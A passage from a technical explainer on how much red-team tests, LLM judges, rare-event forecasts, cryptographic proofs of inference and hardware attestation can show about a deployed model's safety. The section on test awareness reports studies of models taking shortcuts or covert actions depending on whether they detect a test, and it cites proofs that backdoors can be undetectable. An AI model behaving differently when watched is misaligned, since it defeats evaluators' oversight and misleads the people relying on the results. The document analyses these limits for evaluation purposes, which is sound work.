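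$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the rule of three, which Kaur credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. With 3,000 clean attempts, the upper limit is about 0.1%. A service that handles 10 million similar requests a day could therefore fail 10,000 times a day and still have had a 5% chance of passing the test. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the provider would need about 30 million clean attempts.

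The 95% means that if the true failure rate were 0.1%, the test would have found a failure at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that the true rate is below 0.1%, which also depends on what the evaluators had reason to believe before the test.

### Which claims a benchmark can support

Kaur's July 2026 paper applies this arithmetic to eight published sets of test prompts. The table gives the chance that a model with a given failure rate completes a test with no failures. The first column is for a test the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and the second is for a test the size of the largest set in Kaur's audit.

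| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

If a model fails on 1% of prompts, a red team needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of finding no failures below 5%. Seven of the eight prompt sets are large enough for that. For a failure rate of 0.1%, the red team needs 2,995 prompts, more than any of the sets contains. Comparing two models takes more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model's failure rate is 0.5% when the old one's is 1%, evaluators need about 3,700 prompts for each model. With the existing sets, the chance of detecting that difference is between 15% and 59%.

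Kaur assumed the failure rates and took only the sizes from the test sets, so these results don't rank the sets by quality. One set measures whether models refuse harmless requests, and another is a multiple-choice test.

Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. Suppose evaluators run 520 prompts to decide whether a model's failure rate is 1% or 0.5%. A clean result divides the odds on the higher rate by about 14. One failure also favours the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate would fail about five times on average, but it divides the odds by only about 7. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure favours the higher rate, and it shifts the odds slightly more than a clean result would.

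### Attempts that resemble one another

Test prompts often come in families built from the same template, and a model that withstands one member of a family will probably withstand the others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average family size and *ρ* measures how strongly results within a family are correlated. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 3,000 attempts then count as about 880 independent attempts, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%. Kaur notes that this correction is approximate.

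Evaluators also have to say what they counted. Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had led Claude 2 to produce a response more harmful than a reference refusal. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of them were harmful, so the published figures don't give the failure rate per response, which is what matters to users.

The problem is worse when an attacker learns from each attempt, as GPT-Red does. Kaur counts an expert's hundred probes as a single trial if each one builds on the last. A second trial would require starting again with another expert or a fresh copy of the attacker.

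One such trial can still be strong evidence. If a campaign breaks 90% of models that have a certain weakness and only 10% of acceptable ones, its failure against a new model lowers the odds that the model has the weakness by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds that a model's failure rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by the same factor. But if the campaign also breaks 85% of acceptable models, its failure divides the odds by only 1.5. To know how strong the evidence from a failed campaign is, a red team has to try the same campaign on a model known to have the weakness and on one known to be acceptable. According to Kaur, AI companies routinely build models with known weaknesses but almost never report how often their red teams break them.

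### Attackers do not sample at random

The rule of three bounds the failure rate only for requests drawn in the same way as the tested ones. Kaur compared the wording of two popular test sets with 9,089 real conversations and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real ones. The conversations were mostly ordinary use, so this doesn't show that the test prompts are far from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the prompts with.

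An attacker can also repeat a request or reword it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next token, an automatic judge flagged its answers to 1.6% of the requests as harmful. With 10,000 random samples per request, the judge flagged at least one answer to 74% of the requests. An ordinary paraphrase of one request raised the estimated chance that another model, Phi-4, would give a harmful answer from less than one in a million to 19%.

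### When the judge misses failures

Suppose that the hospital's red team uses a judge that recognises 60% of disclosures and never raises a false alarm. The chance that it records a failure on any attempt is then 0.6*p* instead of *p*, and the equation for the upper limit becomes

$$(1-0.6p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{0.6\,n} = \frac{5}{n}.$$

After 3,000 attempts with no recorded failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.17% instead of 0.1%, or almost 17,000 failures in 10 million requests. If the judge recognises only one disclosure in ten, the limit is 1%. These limits assume that the judge misses failures at random. If it never recognises a diagnosis described in everyday words, the run puts no limit on how often that kind of disclosure happens.

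False alarms cause a different problem. Let *s* be the share of failures that the judge catches and *f* the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the share of responses the judge flags:

$$\text{flagged share} = f + (s-f)\,p.$$

With *s* at 60% and *f* at 1%, an agent that never fails would produce about 30 flags in 3,000 attempts, and one that fails 0.1% of the time would produce about 32. Chance alone can easily change the count by five or more, so we cannot tell the two agents apart by the number of flags. People would have to read the flagged responses. For more common failures, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to correct the reported rate for the judge's errors and attach a confidence interval.

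Both methods require good estimates of the judge's error rates, which may differ between attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four judges, all published in 2024, with human labels for the responses of four models under five kinds of attack. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did little better than guessing. On some requests they were nearly unanimous but mostly wrong, so agreement among judges did not guarantee accuracy.

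The people labelled only responses that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. They rated 1,437 of the 6,642 responses as harmful, so most of the flags were false alarms. This selection made the task harder for the other four judges and left out every failure that StrongREJECT had missed. The results are therefore good evidence that automatic judges overcount successful attacks, but they don't show how many failures the judges might miss in a run that reports none. Angell and colleagues used StrongREJECT with a stricter cut-off, so false alarms may account for part of the rise from 1.6% to 74%.

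### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Developers and researchers often compare attack success rates to decide which of two models is safer or which of two attacks is stronger. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of these comparisons are unsound because the rates measure different things or measure them badly.

For example, Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their new attack and 31% for an established one on the same model. The established attack generated one response per request, while the new one generated 392, from which a scoring model picked the most promising. In 392 tries, a request with a 1% chance of success each time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

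Chouldechova and colleagues then tried repetition on one of the models in a large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods. They sent each of 160 unmodified requests 50 times, with a setting that makes responses more random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had a reported success rate of 88% on that model. The two figures come from different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but most of the other jailbreaks scored below 60%.

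Some of the requests may not be harmful. Among those 160 were requests for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that the policy allowed. A model that answers harmless requests gets a worse safety score for doing so.

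Even when two equally safe models receive the same requests and the same number of tries, a judge's errors can make them look different. Suppose attacks on models A and B both truly succeed half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. If it flags 76% of A's harmful responses and 16% of its harmless ones, A's reported attack success rate is 46%. If it flags 90% of B's harmful responses and 30% of its harmless ones, B's reported rate is 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each model and each attack.

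### Forecasting failures from the worst cases

A test that finds no failures still provides information about rare ones, because some requests come closer to causing a failure than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this information to predict how a model will behave when it receives far more requests than its evaluators could test.

For each test request, they first measure the probability that the model gives a particular harmful response. Then they look only at the highest probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other rare extremes, suggests a pattern for how the maximum grows as the number of requests increases. If *Q*(*n*) is the probability that only one request in *n* exceeds, the pattern is

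$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

where *C* and *k* are constants. Jones and colleagues estimate them by fitting a line, on suitable scales, to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

For example, suppose the worst request in 100 has a 10⁻⁸ probability of causing a failure, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. Multiplying the number of requests by ten halved the exponent, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the worst request in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the worst in 100,000. The evaluators would have seen no failures in their 1,000 requests, but they should expect 100,000 requests to include one that fails one time in ten.

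Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous substances, using up to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while forecasts from a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time. The method also did well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being switched off.

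Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller test with sampled responses, the method was 75% accurate at predicting whether any request would succeed more than half the time.

Measuring a small probability by ordinary sampling takes many responses. Angell and colleagues reduce the number by sampling from a version of the model altered to misbehave more often, then correcting for the alteration. If a harmful response has a probability of 1 in 10 in the altered model and 1 in 10,000 in the real one, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights.

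Angell and colleagues also tested how well their estimates forecast results on new requests. They split 7,725 paraphrased requests at random, and the estimates for 30% of them accurately predicted the worst cases in the other 70%. This supports the general approach, but the test was easier than Jones and colleagues' because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first and paraphrases of the same request could appear in both.

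Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead of an altered one, and keep shifting effort towards partial responses that seem likely to end in failure. These methods produce estimates that may be too high or too low, whereas the search by Nazeri and colleagues proves a lower bound on the chance of harm. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that, for very rare outputs, some estimators find no examples and return zero. That zero is no better as proof of safety than a red-team run that finds nothing.

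None of these forecasts covers an attacker who adapts. Jones and colleagues assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and they checked forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase in scale.

### Harms and users missing from the test

More attempts don't help if the test leaves out the people or situations in which the failures occur. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, sent 75 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B in English and recorded no unsafe responses. The same requests, machine-translated into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, produced 35 unsafe responses out of 375, or 9.3%. By the exact version of the rule of three, the English result gives an upper limit of 3.9%, less than half the rate measured in the other languages. Testing more English requests and again finding no failures would have lowered that limit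 further, making it even less accurate for users of those languages.

The experiment was small, and another model labelled the responses, but no native speakers checked its labels. Gaikwad therefore presents it as proof that such gaps exist rather than a measurement of their size. Similar gaps have occurred in medicine. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

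A test can also leave out kinds of harm. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, examined three safety benchmarks for agents that use tools. They turned each benchmark's unsafe cases into a short list of rules that would have prevented them, and gave the rules to the agent. Then they had a language model generate new situations with the same tools. More than 20% of the new cases still led to unsafe actions. None of these cases needed a malicious user. In a typical case, an agent might find two people with the same name and choose one without asking, which at the hospital could send a letter to the wrong patient. The exact percentage depends on how well the rules represent each benchmark and on the model that judged the actions, but the cases show that an agent can follow every rule drawn from a benchmark and still act unsafely.

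### Models that behave differently when tested

The rule of three also assumes that a model behaves the same under test as in use. Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that if every test contains signs that it is a test, testing cannot distinguish a model that always follows its developer's rules from one that follows them only when it detects those signs. Both produce the same results, however many tests are run. The theorem assumes that a model can detect the signs and act on them, and that evaluators see only its behaviour. Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to follow rules only when it detected such signs, which shows that such a model is possible but not that any company has released one.

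Current models can often recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which was which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. These scores measure whether models can tell the difference when asked, not whether they behave differently when they do.

Evidence about behaviour is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six looked less safe in the tests than they were in real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct objective shifted its results in one direction, and telling it an incorrect objective shifted them in the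 other.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a large change in the other direction, from a small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Given a task with a tempting shortcut, the model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The added sentence revealed both that the task was a test and what it measured, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's. The experiment used one artificial task, and peralice calls the work tentative.

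*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites further evidence from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. A model took more covert actions when researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and fewer when they added such reasoning.

In 43% of the audit records in Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, an automated judge concluded that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company's report gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the test results for the effect. Evaluators can't assume that a model is somewhat less safe in use than under test, because evaluation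 awareness has sometimes made other models behave more safely and sometimes less safely.

A dishonest developer could also hide a failure on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can give any model a backdoor that no efficient test of its outputs can detect. It also proves, again under standard assumptions, that the trainer can give certain models trained on random features a backdoor that stays undetectable even to someone who has the weights and training data.

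## What can a cryptographic proof show about an AI computation?

The hospital cannot tell from the agent's replies whether the provider serves the model the evaluators tested (claim B). *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider can cut costs by secretly switching to a smaller model. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that a routing service between the customer and the developer could make the switch, or an attacker could tamper with the reply in transit.

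### Commitments and the statement to prove

The provider starts by publishing a commitment to the weights. The simplest kind uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short value, often 32 bytes. Nobody knows how to find two files with the same value, so the commitment is binding: the provider cannot later pass off other weights as the committed ones. If the weights are secret, the commitment should also be hiding, meaning that it doesn't reveal them. A plain hash falls short of this because anyone who guesses the file can hash the guess and compare. *IMMACULATE* (2026) gives the standard remedy of adding a random value to the data before hashing.

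Often the provider needs to open only part of a commitment, which a Merkle tree makes possible. The provider splits the weights into blocks, hashes each block, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. With about a million blocks, the provider can open one by showing that block and 20 hashes, which the checker uses to recompute the path to that final hash.

Let *c* be the published commitment, *x* the input and *y* the output. The provider proves that it knows weights *W* for which

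$$\mathrm{Commit}(W) = c \quad\text{and}\quad F(W, x) = y,$$

where *F* is the exact computation that the model performs. The word "knows" is necessary because a 32-byte value cannot be unique. Other weights with the same hash exist, but nobody can find them.

For a model that picks tokens at random, the statement should also fix the random numbers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) derives them from a value that the client supplies, which stops the provider from trying different random numbers until it gets a reply it likes. If the provider adds its own instructions to the hospital's letter, the input *x* includes those instructions, and the hospital needs to know them to make sense of the proof.

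A proof system for such statements should have three properties:

- Completeness: a provider that computed *y* honestly can produce a proof that the checker accepts.
- Soundness: a provider whose statement is false has only a negligible chance of producing one.
- Zero knowledge: the proof reveals nothing about *W* except that the statement is true.

Soundness here allows a tiny chance of error, whereas it allows none for the network verifiers described earlier. Solberg puts the chance at 2⁻¹⁰³ for the Sable system, or about one in 10³¹, and *NANOZK* gives a figure below 10⁻³⁷ for another system. These figures depend on the assumption that the attacker cannot break the underlying cryptography.

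### Checking without recomputing

If checking a result took as much work as computing it, the hospital might as well run the model itself. A test that the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s shows how checking can be cheaper. Suppose that a provider multiplies two matrices and claims that *AB* = *C*, where

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

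The checker picks a random vector *r* and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. With *r* = (1, 2), *Br* is (17, 23), and *A*(*Br*) is (63, 143). *Cr* is also (63, 143), so the checker accepts. If the provider had changed the 50 to 51, *Cr* would be (63, 145), and the checker would reject the claim.

Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. The test needs only three products of a matrix and a vector, or three million multiplications.

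A wrong answer can pass by luck. For example, the checker would miss the change from 50 to 51 if the second number in *r* were 0. If the checker draws each number in *r* from *q* possible values, any wrong *C* passes with probability at most 1/*q*, so a large *q* or a few repetitions make the risk negligible.

The provider must also fix *C* before it learns *r*. If it knew that *r* would be (1, 2), it could change the bottom row of *C* to 45 and 49, and *Cr* would still be (63, 143). In a live exchange, the checker can wait for *C* before choosing *r*. For a proof that anyone can check later, the provider calculates *r* by hashing everything it has sent so far, which is called the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. Any change to *C* then changes *r* unpredictably. But the provider can try many false versions of *C* in private, which is why the chance that a false version passes has to be so small.

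### From one matrix to a whole network

Freivalds' test requires the checker to have all three matrices, but one of them may contain secret weights. Many systems for large models therefore use the sumcheck protocol. Each entry of a matrix product is a long sum, and the protocol proves the value of such a sum without the checker seeing or adding up the terms.

Suppose a provider has committed to four numbers and claims that they add up to 10.

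| | *b* = 0 | *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0 | 3 | 1 |
| *a* = 1 | 4 | 2 |

The provider extends the table to a function *g*(*a*, *b*) that changes at a constant rate along each row and column, so *g* also has values outside the table, such as at *a* = 5.

1. The provider sends the row totals as a formula, 4 + 2*a*. The checker confirms that the totals for *a* = 0 and *a* = 1, which are 4 and 6, add up to 10. It then picks a random *a*, say 5, for which the formula gives 14.
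2. The provider now has to show that *g*(5, 0) + *g*(5, 1) = 14. It sends the formula 8 − 2*b*. The checker confirms that 8 and 6 add up to 14 and picks *b* = 7, for which the formula gives −6.
3. The provider uses its commitment to prove that *g*(5, 7) really is −6.

A provider that claimed a total of 11 would have to send a false formula in step 1, such as 5 + *a*. The false formula agrees with the true one only at *a* = 1, so a random choice of *a* almost always leaves the provider with another false claim to defend. The last claim is about a single value, which the commitment fixes. A sum of a billion terms needs only about 30 rounds.

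To prove a whole network, the provider starts with a claim about the output and reduces it to claims about the layer before, continuing until the remaining claims concern only the committed weights and the input, which the checker knows. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025), the provider instead proves small pieces of each layer separately and merges the proofs in pairs. Each merged proof shows that a checker would have accepted the two it replaces, so the final proof stays small however large the network is.

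Generating text complicates the proof because the network runs again for every token. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) avoids proving each run separately by proving the finished sequence as a whole.

### Why some functions cost more, and why weights become integers

Proof systems handle additions and multiplications directly, but transformers also need square roots, divisions and exponentials. Some earlier systems imitated one such operation with thousands of simple steps. In Qu and colleagues' system, the provider instead states the result and proves it correct. For example, the provider can show that the square root of 50, rounded down, is 7 by proving that 7² ≤ 50 < 8². Proof systems don't handle comparisons directly either, so the provider shows that the differences 50 − 7² = 1 and (8² − 1) − 50 = 13 both appear in a public table of small non-negative numbers.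 For exponentials, a table lists every permitted input with its output.

These lookups took 12.1 of the 21.8 seconds that zkGPT needed to prove a run of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. In Wang's measurements, a softmax over about 74,000 numbers took 11 hours to prove, or half a second per number. A matrix product that normally takes 88 million multiplications took 57 hours, or about two thousandths of a second per multiplication. Proving the product takes less time per operation because, as in Freivalds' test, the proof never repeats the individual multiplications.

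Proof systems also calculate in whole numbers modulo a large prime, not in floating-point numbers, so developers round the weights and all intermediate values to integers on a chosen scale. With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 1.274 becomes 127.

Arithmetic modulo a prime creates another risk. Modulo 7, the numbers 15 and 1 are the same, so a dishonest provider could replace one with the other and still satisfy the equations. Sable's prime is about 2 billion, and a single sum in a transformer can reach 1 billion, so Solberg had to prove for every step that the numbers stay below the prime.

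The proof is about the integer model, which does not behave exactly like the original. On a standard collection of Wikipedia text, Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Scores on exam questions and school mathematics changed less, staying within 1.7 percentage points of the original for two newer Qwen models. So for claim B, the evaluators would have to test the integer model.

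### What a proof costs

*The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby and colleagues, early 2023) compared proof systems on multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks with no attention layers. Researchers have since moved on to language models, and in 2026 several groups further reduced the computation that proving requires. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) commits to a whole computation but proves only a sample of its parts. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to every intermediate value and opens a few of them along random paths from output to input. FlashProve, Anthropic's system, proves runs of Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta.

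A company or other private developer produced, or helped to produce, the figures marked with an asterisk.

| System | Model size | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT, Qu and colleagues | 124 million | 21.8 s | 0.35 s | 101 KB | One run of the network, weights hidden |
| ZK-DeepSeek, Wang | 671 billion | 57 hours for one matrix product | 0.3 s | 32–36 KB | Single components, weights hidden |
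| DeepProve*, Gailly and colleagues | 124 and 270 million | 174 and 86 tokens a minute | 1–3.7 s | – | Every token of a reply, weights hidden |
| *Seal, Then Sample** | 70 billion | 1,259 s | 46.3 s | 4.34 MiB | 5 of 163 parts of the computation |
| Random paths*, Anchuri and colleagues | 7 billion | Milliseconds | – | Moderately larger than full proofs | Statistical |
| Sable*, Solberg | 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 19 s | 134.8 MiB | Every token of a reply, weights not hidden |
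| FlashProve*, Anthropic | 401 billion | About 9 s for 1,024 tokens | – | 18.8 MB | One token by default, weights hidden |

The times can't be ranked fairly because they come from different hardware and input lengths. ZK-DeepSeek's entry is the least comparable because Wang timed only separate components and never proved a complete run of the 671-billion-parameter model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that an independent rerun of DeepProve reached 89% of the published speed.

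The table also leaves out Attestable, a vendor that claims 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company has not named its proof system, so outsiders cannot judge what the proofs guarantee.

Proving still takes much longer than ordinary inference. Sable needs 41 to 50 times as long to prove a reply as to compute it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. Proving has become much faster since 2024, when zkLLM took over 13 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens. Solberg calculates that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token.

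At public prices for graphics chips, a Sable proof of a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. If the hospital's agent handled 1,000 such requests a day, the proofs would cost $64 a day. Each day the hospital would have to download about 140 gigabytes of proofs, and checking them would take more than five hours on one processor core. The proofs also leak information about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model, and the hospital would receive that many in less than three weeks. Sable in its present form therefore suits open-weight models.

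FlashProve hides the weights but proves less about each reply. By default, one proof shows only that a single token was the model's most likely continuation of the preceding text. Each proof takes about nine seconds, so proving a 300-token reply this way would take 45 minutes. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. According to Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, FlashProve does not check random sampling, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes. Machine-checked proofs in Lean show that FlashProve's protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge, but they do not cover the code that implements it.

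Xia and colleagues give several reasons why proving is computationally demanding. AI chips are fastest at multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use 256-bit ones. The provider also has to record and commit to every intermediate value. For one 16,384-token sequence, Sable's record contains about 600 billion numbers, which is too many for the machine's memory. The program therefore works through the model layer by layer and recalculates values when it needs them again. Using faster chips for a single step may not help much, because another step then becomes the bottleneck.

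Proving only part of the computation takes less computation, but the chance of catching a dishonest provider then depends on how much it altered. Suppose 5 of the 163 parts are chosen at random. A provider that swaps in a smaller model alters almost every part and will almost certainly be caught. One that tampers with a single part on every request has a 3% chance of being caught each time, and about a 96% chance of being caught at least once in 100 requests. Here too, the provider must not be able to influence the choice. In the main tests of *Seal, Then Sample*, the choice depended only on the provider's own commitment, with no random value from outside, so a provider could keep changing its commitment until the choice missed the altered parts.

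The guarantee from Anchuri and colleagues also depends on the observation that models that behave differently produce clearly different intermediate values. The attacks they tried failed, but a cleverer one might succeed. They recommend the method for audits in which a provider expects many requests and a penalty if it cheats.

### Proofs about training

A proof of training shows that a stated procedure, applied to committed data, produced the committed weights. At every training step, it has to cover the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each weight, and the adjustment itself.

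So far, proving training steps is practical only for small jobs. VeriLoRA, one of the systems that Xia and colleagues review, does this for a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, one step takes two to four minutes to prove, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself takes to run. Proving a run of 1,000 steps would take 34 to 69 hours. Training a model from scratch adjusts all the weights and takes far more computation.

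Developers can avoid much of this computation by proving a narrower claim. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that the finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs that an auditor chooses. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, generating the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds, however long the training lasted, and checking it takes less than half a second. But the proof doesn't show how the model reached that score or which data it learned from.

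Other proofs concern how a developer handled the training data. A VeriDP proof shows that each training step limited the influence of individual records and added the promised amount of random noise. Together, these measures are meant to keep the model from revealing those records. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its data and weights and can later prove that its answers to an auditor's questions about them are correct.

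A proof of training does not show that the data is trustworthy. If an attacker planted a backdoor in the training set before the developer committed to it, a valid proof would still show that the developer trained on the poisoned data as stated.

### Computing on data that the provider cannot read

The hospital may also want to keep its patients' records from the provider. A zero-knowledge proof can hide the provider's weights from the hospital, but it doesn't hide the hospital's letter from the provider, which needs the letter to run the model. Two other cryptographic methods address this.

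Homomorphic encryption lets a provider calculate with encrypted data. In a toy example, the hospital wants to triple the number 7 without revealing it. It adds a secret mask of 20 and sends 27. The provider returns 81, and the hospital subtracts 3 × 20 to get 21. Real schemes can also multiply encrypted numbers together, which a network needs, but this takes much more computation.

In multi-party computation, several providers each work on a piece of the data that reveals nothing on its own. The hospital could split 7 into 30 and −23 and send one piece to each of two providers. Each provider multiplies its piece by 3, and the results, 90 and −69, add up to 21. Neither learns the original number unless they share their pieces.

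Neither method by itself shows that the answer is correct. If the first provider returned 84 instead of 81, the hospital would subtract 60, get 24 and see nothing wrong. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists homomorphic encryption as offering no verification and multi-party computation as offering only limited verification.

Both methods also require a lot of computing resources for language models. *Cachemir* (2026) runs models with up to 8 billion parameters on encrypted data. With its settings, a full-size encrypted block holds about 33,000 numbers and takes up roughly 29 megabytes, or 440 times as much space as the same numbers in a common 16-bit format. *TurboFHE* (2026) spreads the work over several graphics chips, but an earlier system ran slower on eight chips than on four because the links between them were too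 slow. Multi-party computation avoids some of this arithmetic, but the parties have to exchange large amounts of data.

Hiding inputs from the provider can still make verification easier. For example, a provider that cannot read requests cannot treat a test request differently from a real one. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) uses private inference to build checks that require less computation than zero-knowledge proofs.

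### What the statement leaves out

A valid proof does not show that the model is safe, since the committed model may itself give harmful replies.

For claim B, the hospital also has to know that the committed weights are the ones the evaluators tested. A provider could give the evaluators one model, commit to another, and truthfully prove that every later reply came from the committed one. If the evaluators had the weights, they could calculate the commitment themselves and publish it with their results. Otherwise, the provider could prove that each answer in the evaluation came from the committed model. Peng and colleagues describe another option, a proof that the committed model achieved the reported score on a stated set of tests. In each case, the hospital has to check that the proofs it receives refer to the same commitment.

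A proof about one output also doesn't show that the provider reported all the others. Suppose the agent fails a safety test in nine runs out of ten. A provider that repeats the test 20 times with different random numbers has an 88% chance of getting at least one pass, and it can publish that run with a valid proof. The hospital would need a complete record of what the provider's machines had computed to notice the missing runs.

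## Can secure hardware and statistical checks do the same job more cheaply?

A cryptographic proof of a reply takes far longer to produce than the reply. The hospital can get evidence for claim B, that the provider serves the model the evaluators tested, with far less computation. It can rely on a chip that reports what it has loaded, but must then trust the chip's maker. It can also have someone check a random sample of replies, but the check may miss a substitution.

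### How attestation works

A trusted execution environment is a region of a chip that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from the machine's operator. The processor encrypts the region's memory, so the operator's software can read only scrambled data. On cloud servers, the region usually holds a whole virtual machine. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Recent NVIDIA graphics chips have a similar mode.

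Attestation lets the hospital check what is running there:

1. When the virtual machine starts, trusted firmware hashes its initial code and settings. This hash is the launch measurement.
2. The program in the virtual machine loads the weights, hashes them and stops if the result differs from a value written into its own code. Anyone who swaps the weights must also change the program, which changes the launch measurement.
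3. The hospital sends a random number. The chip puts this number and the measurement into a report and signs it with a secret key. The provider can't reuse an old report, because it would contain the wrong number.
4. The hospital checks the signature, confirms that the manufacturer has certified the key and compares the measurement with the expected value.

The evaluators can calculate the expected value from the program and weights they tested and publish it with their results. A matching report then supports claim B. If the program doesn't hash the weights, the report is not evidence about them.

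Unlike the cryptographic proofs, attestation works with the original floating-point model, so nobody has to convert the model to integers and retest it. It can also stop the provider's staff from reading the hospital's letters, as long as the program doesn't send the letters elsewhere.

A large model does most of its arithmetic on graphics chips, so the hospital needs evidence about those too. Intel runs a service that checks the virtual machine's report and forwards the graphics chip's evidence to NVIDIA for verification. NVIDIA also supplies reference values for comparison.

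The launch measurement covers the program only as it started. If a bug lets an attacker replace the weights later, the measurement stays the same. Formal verification of the program could rule out some such bugs.

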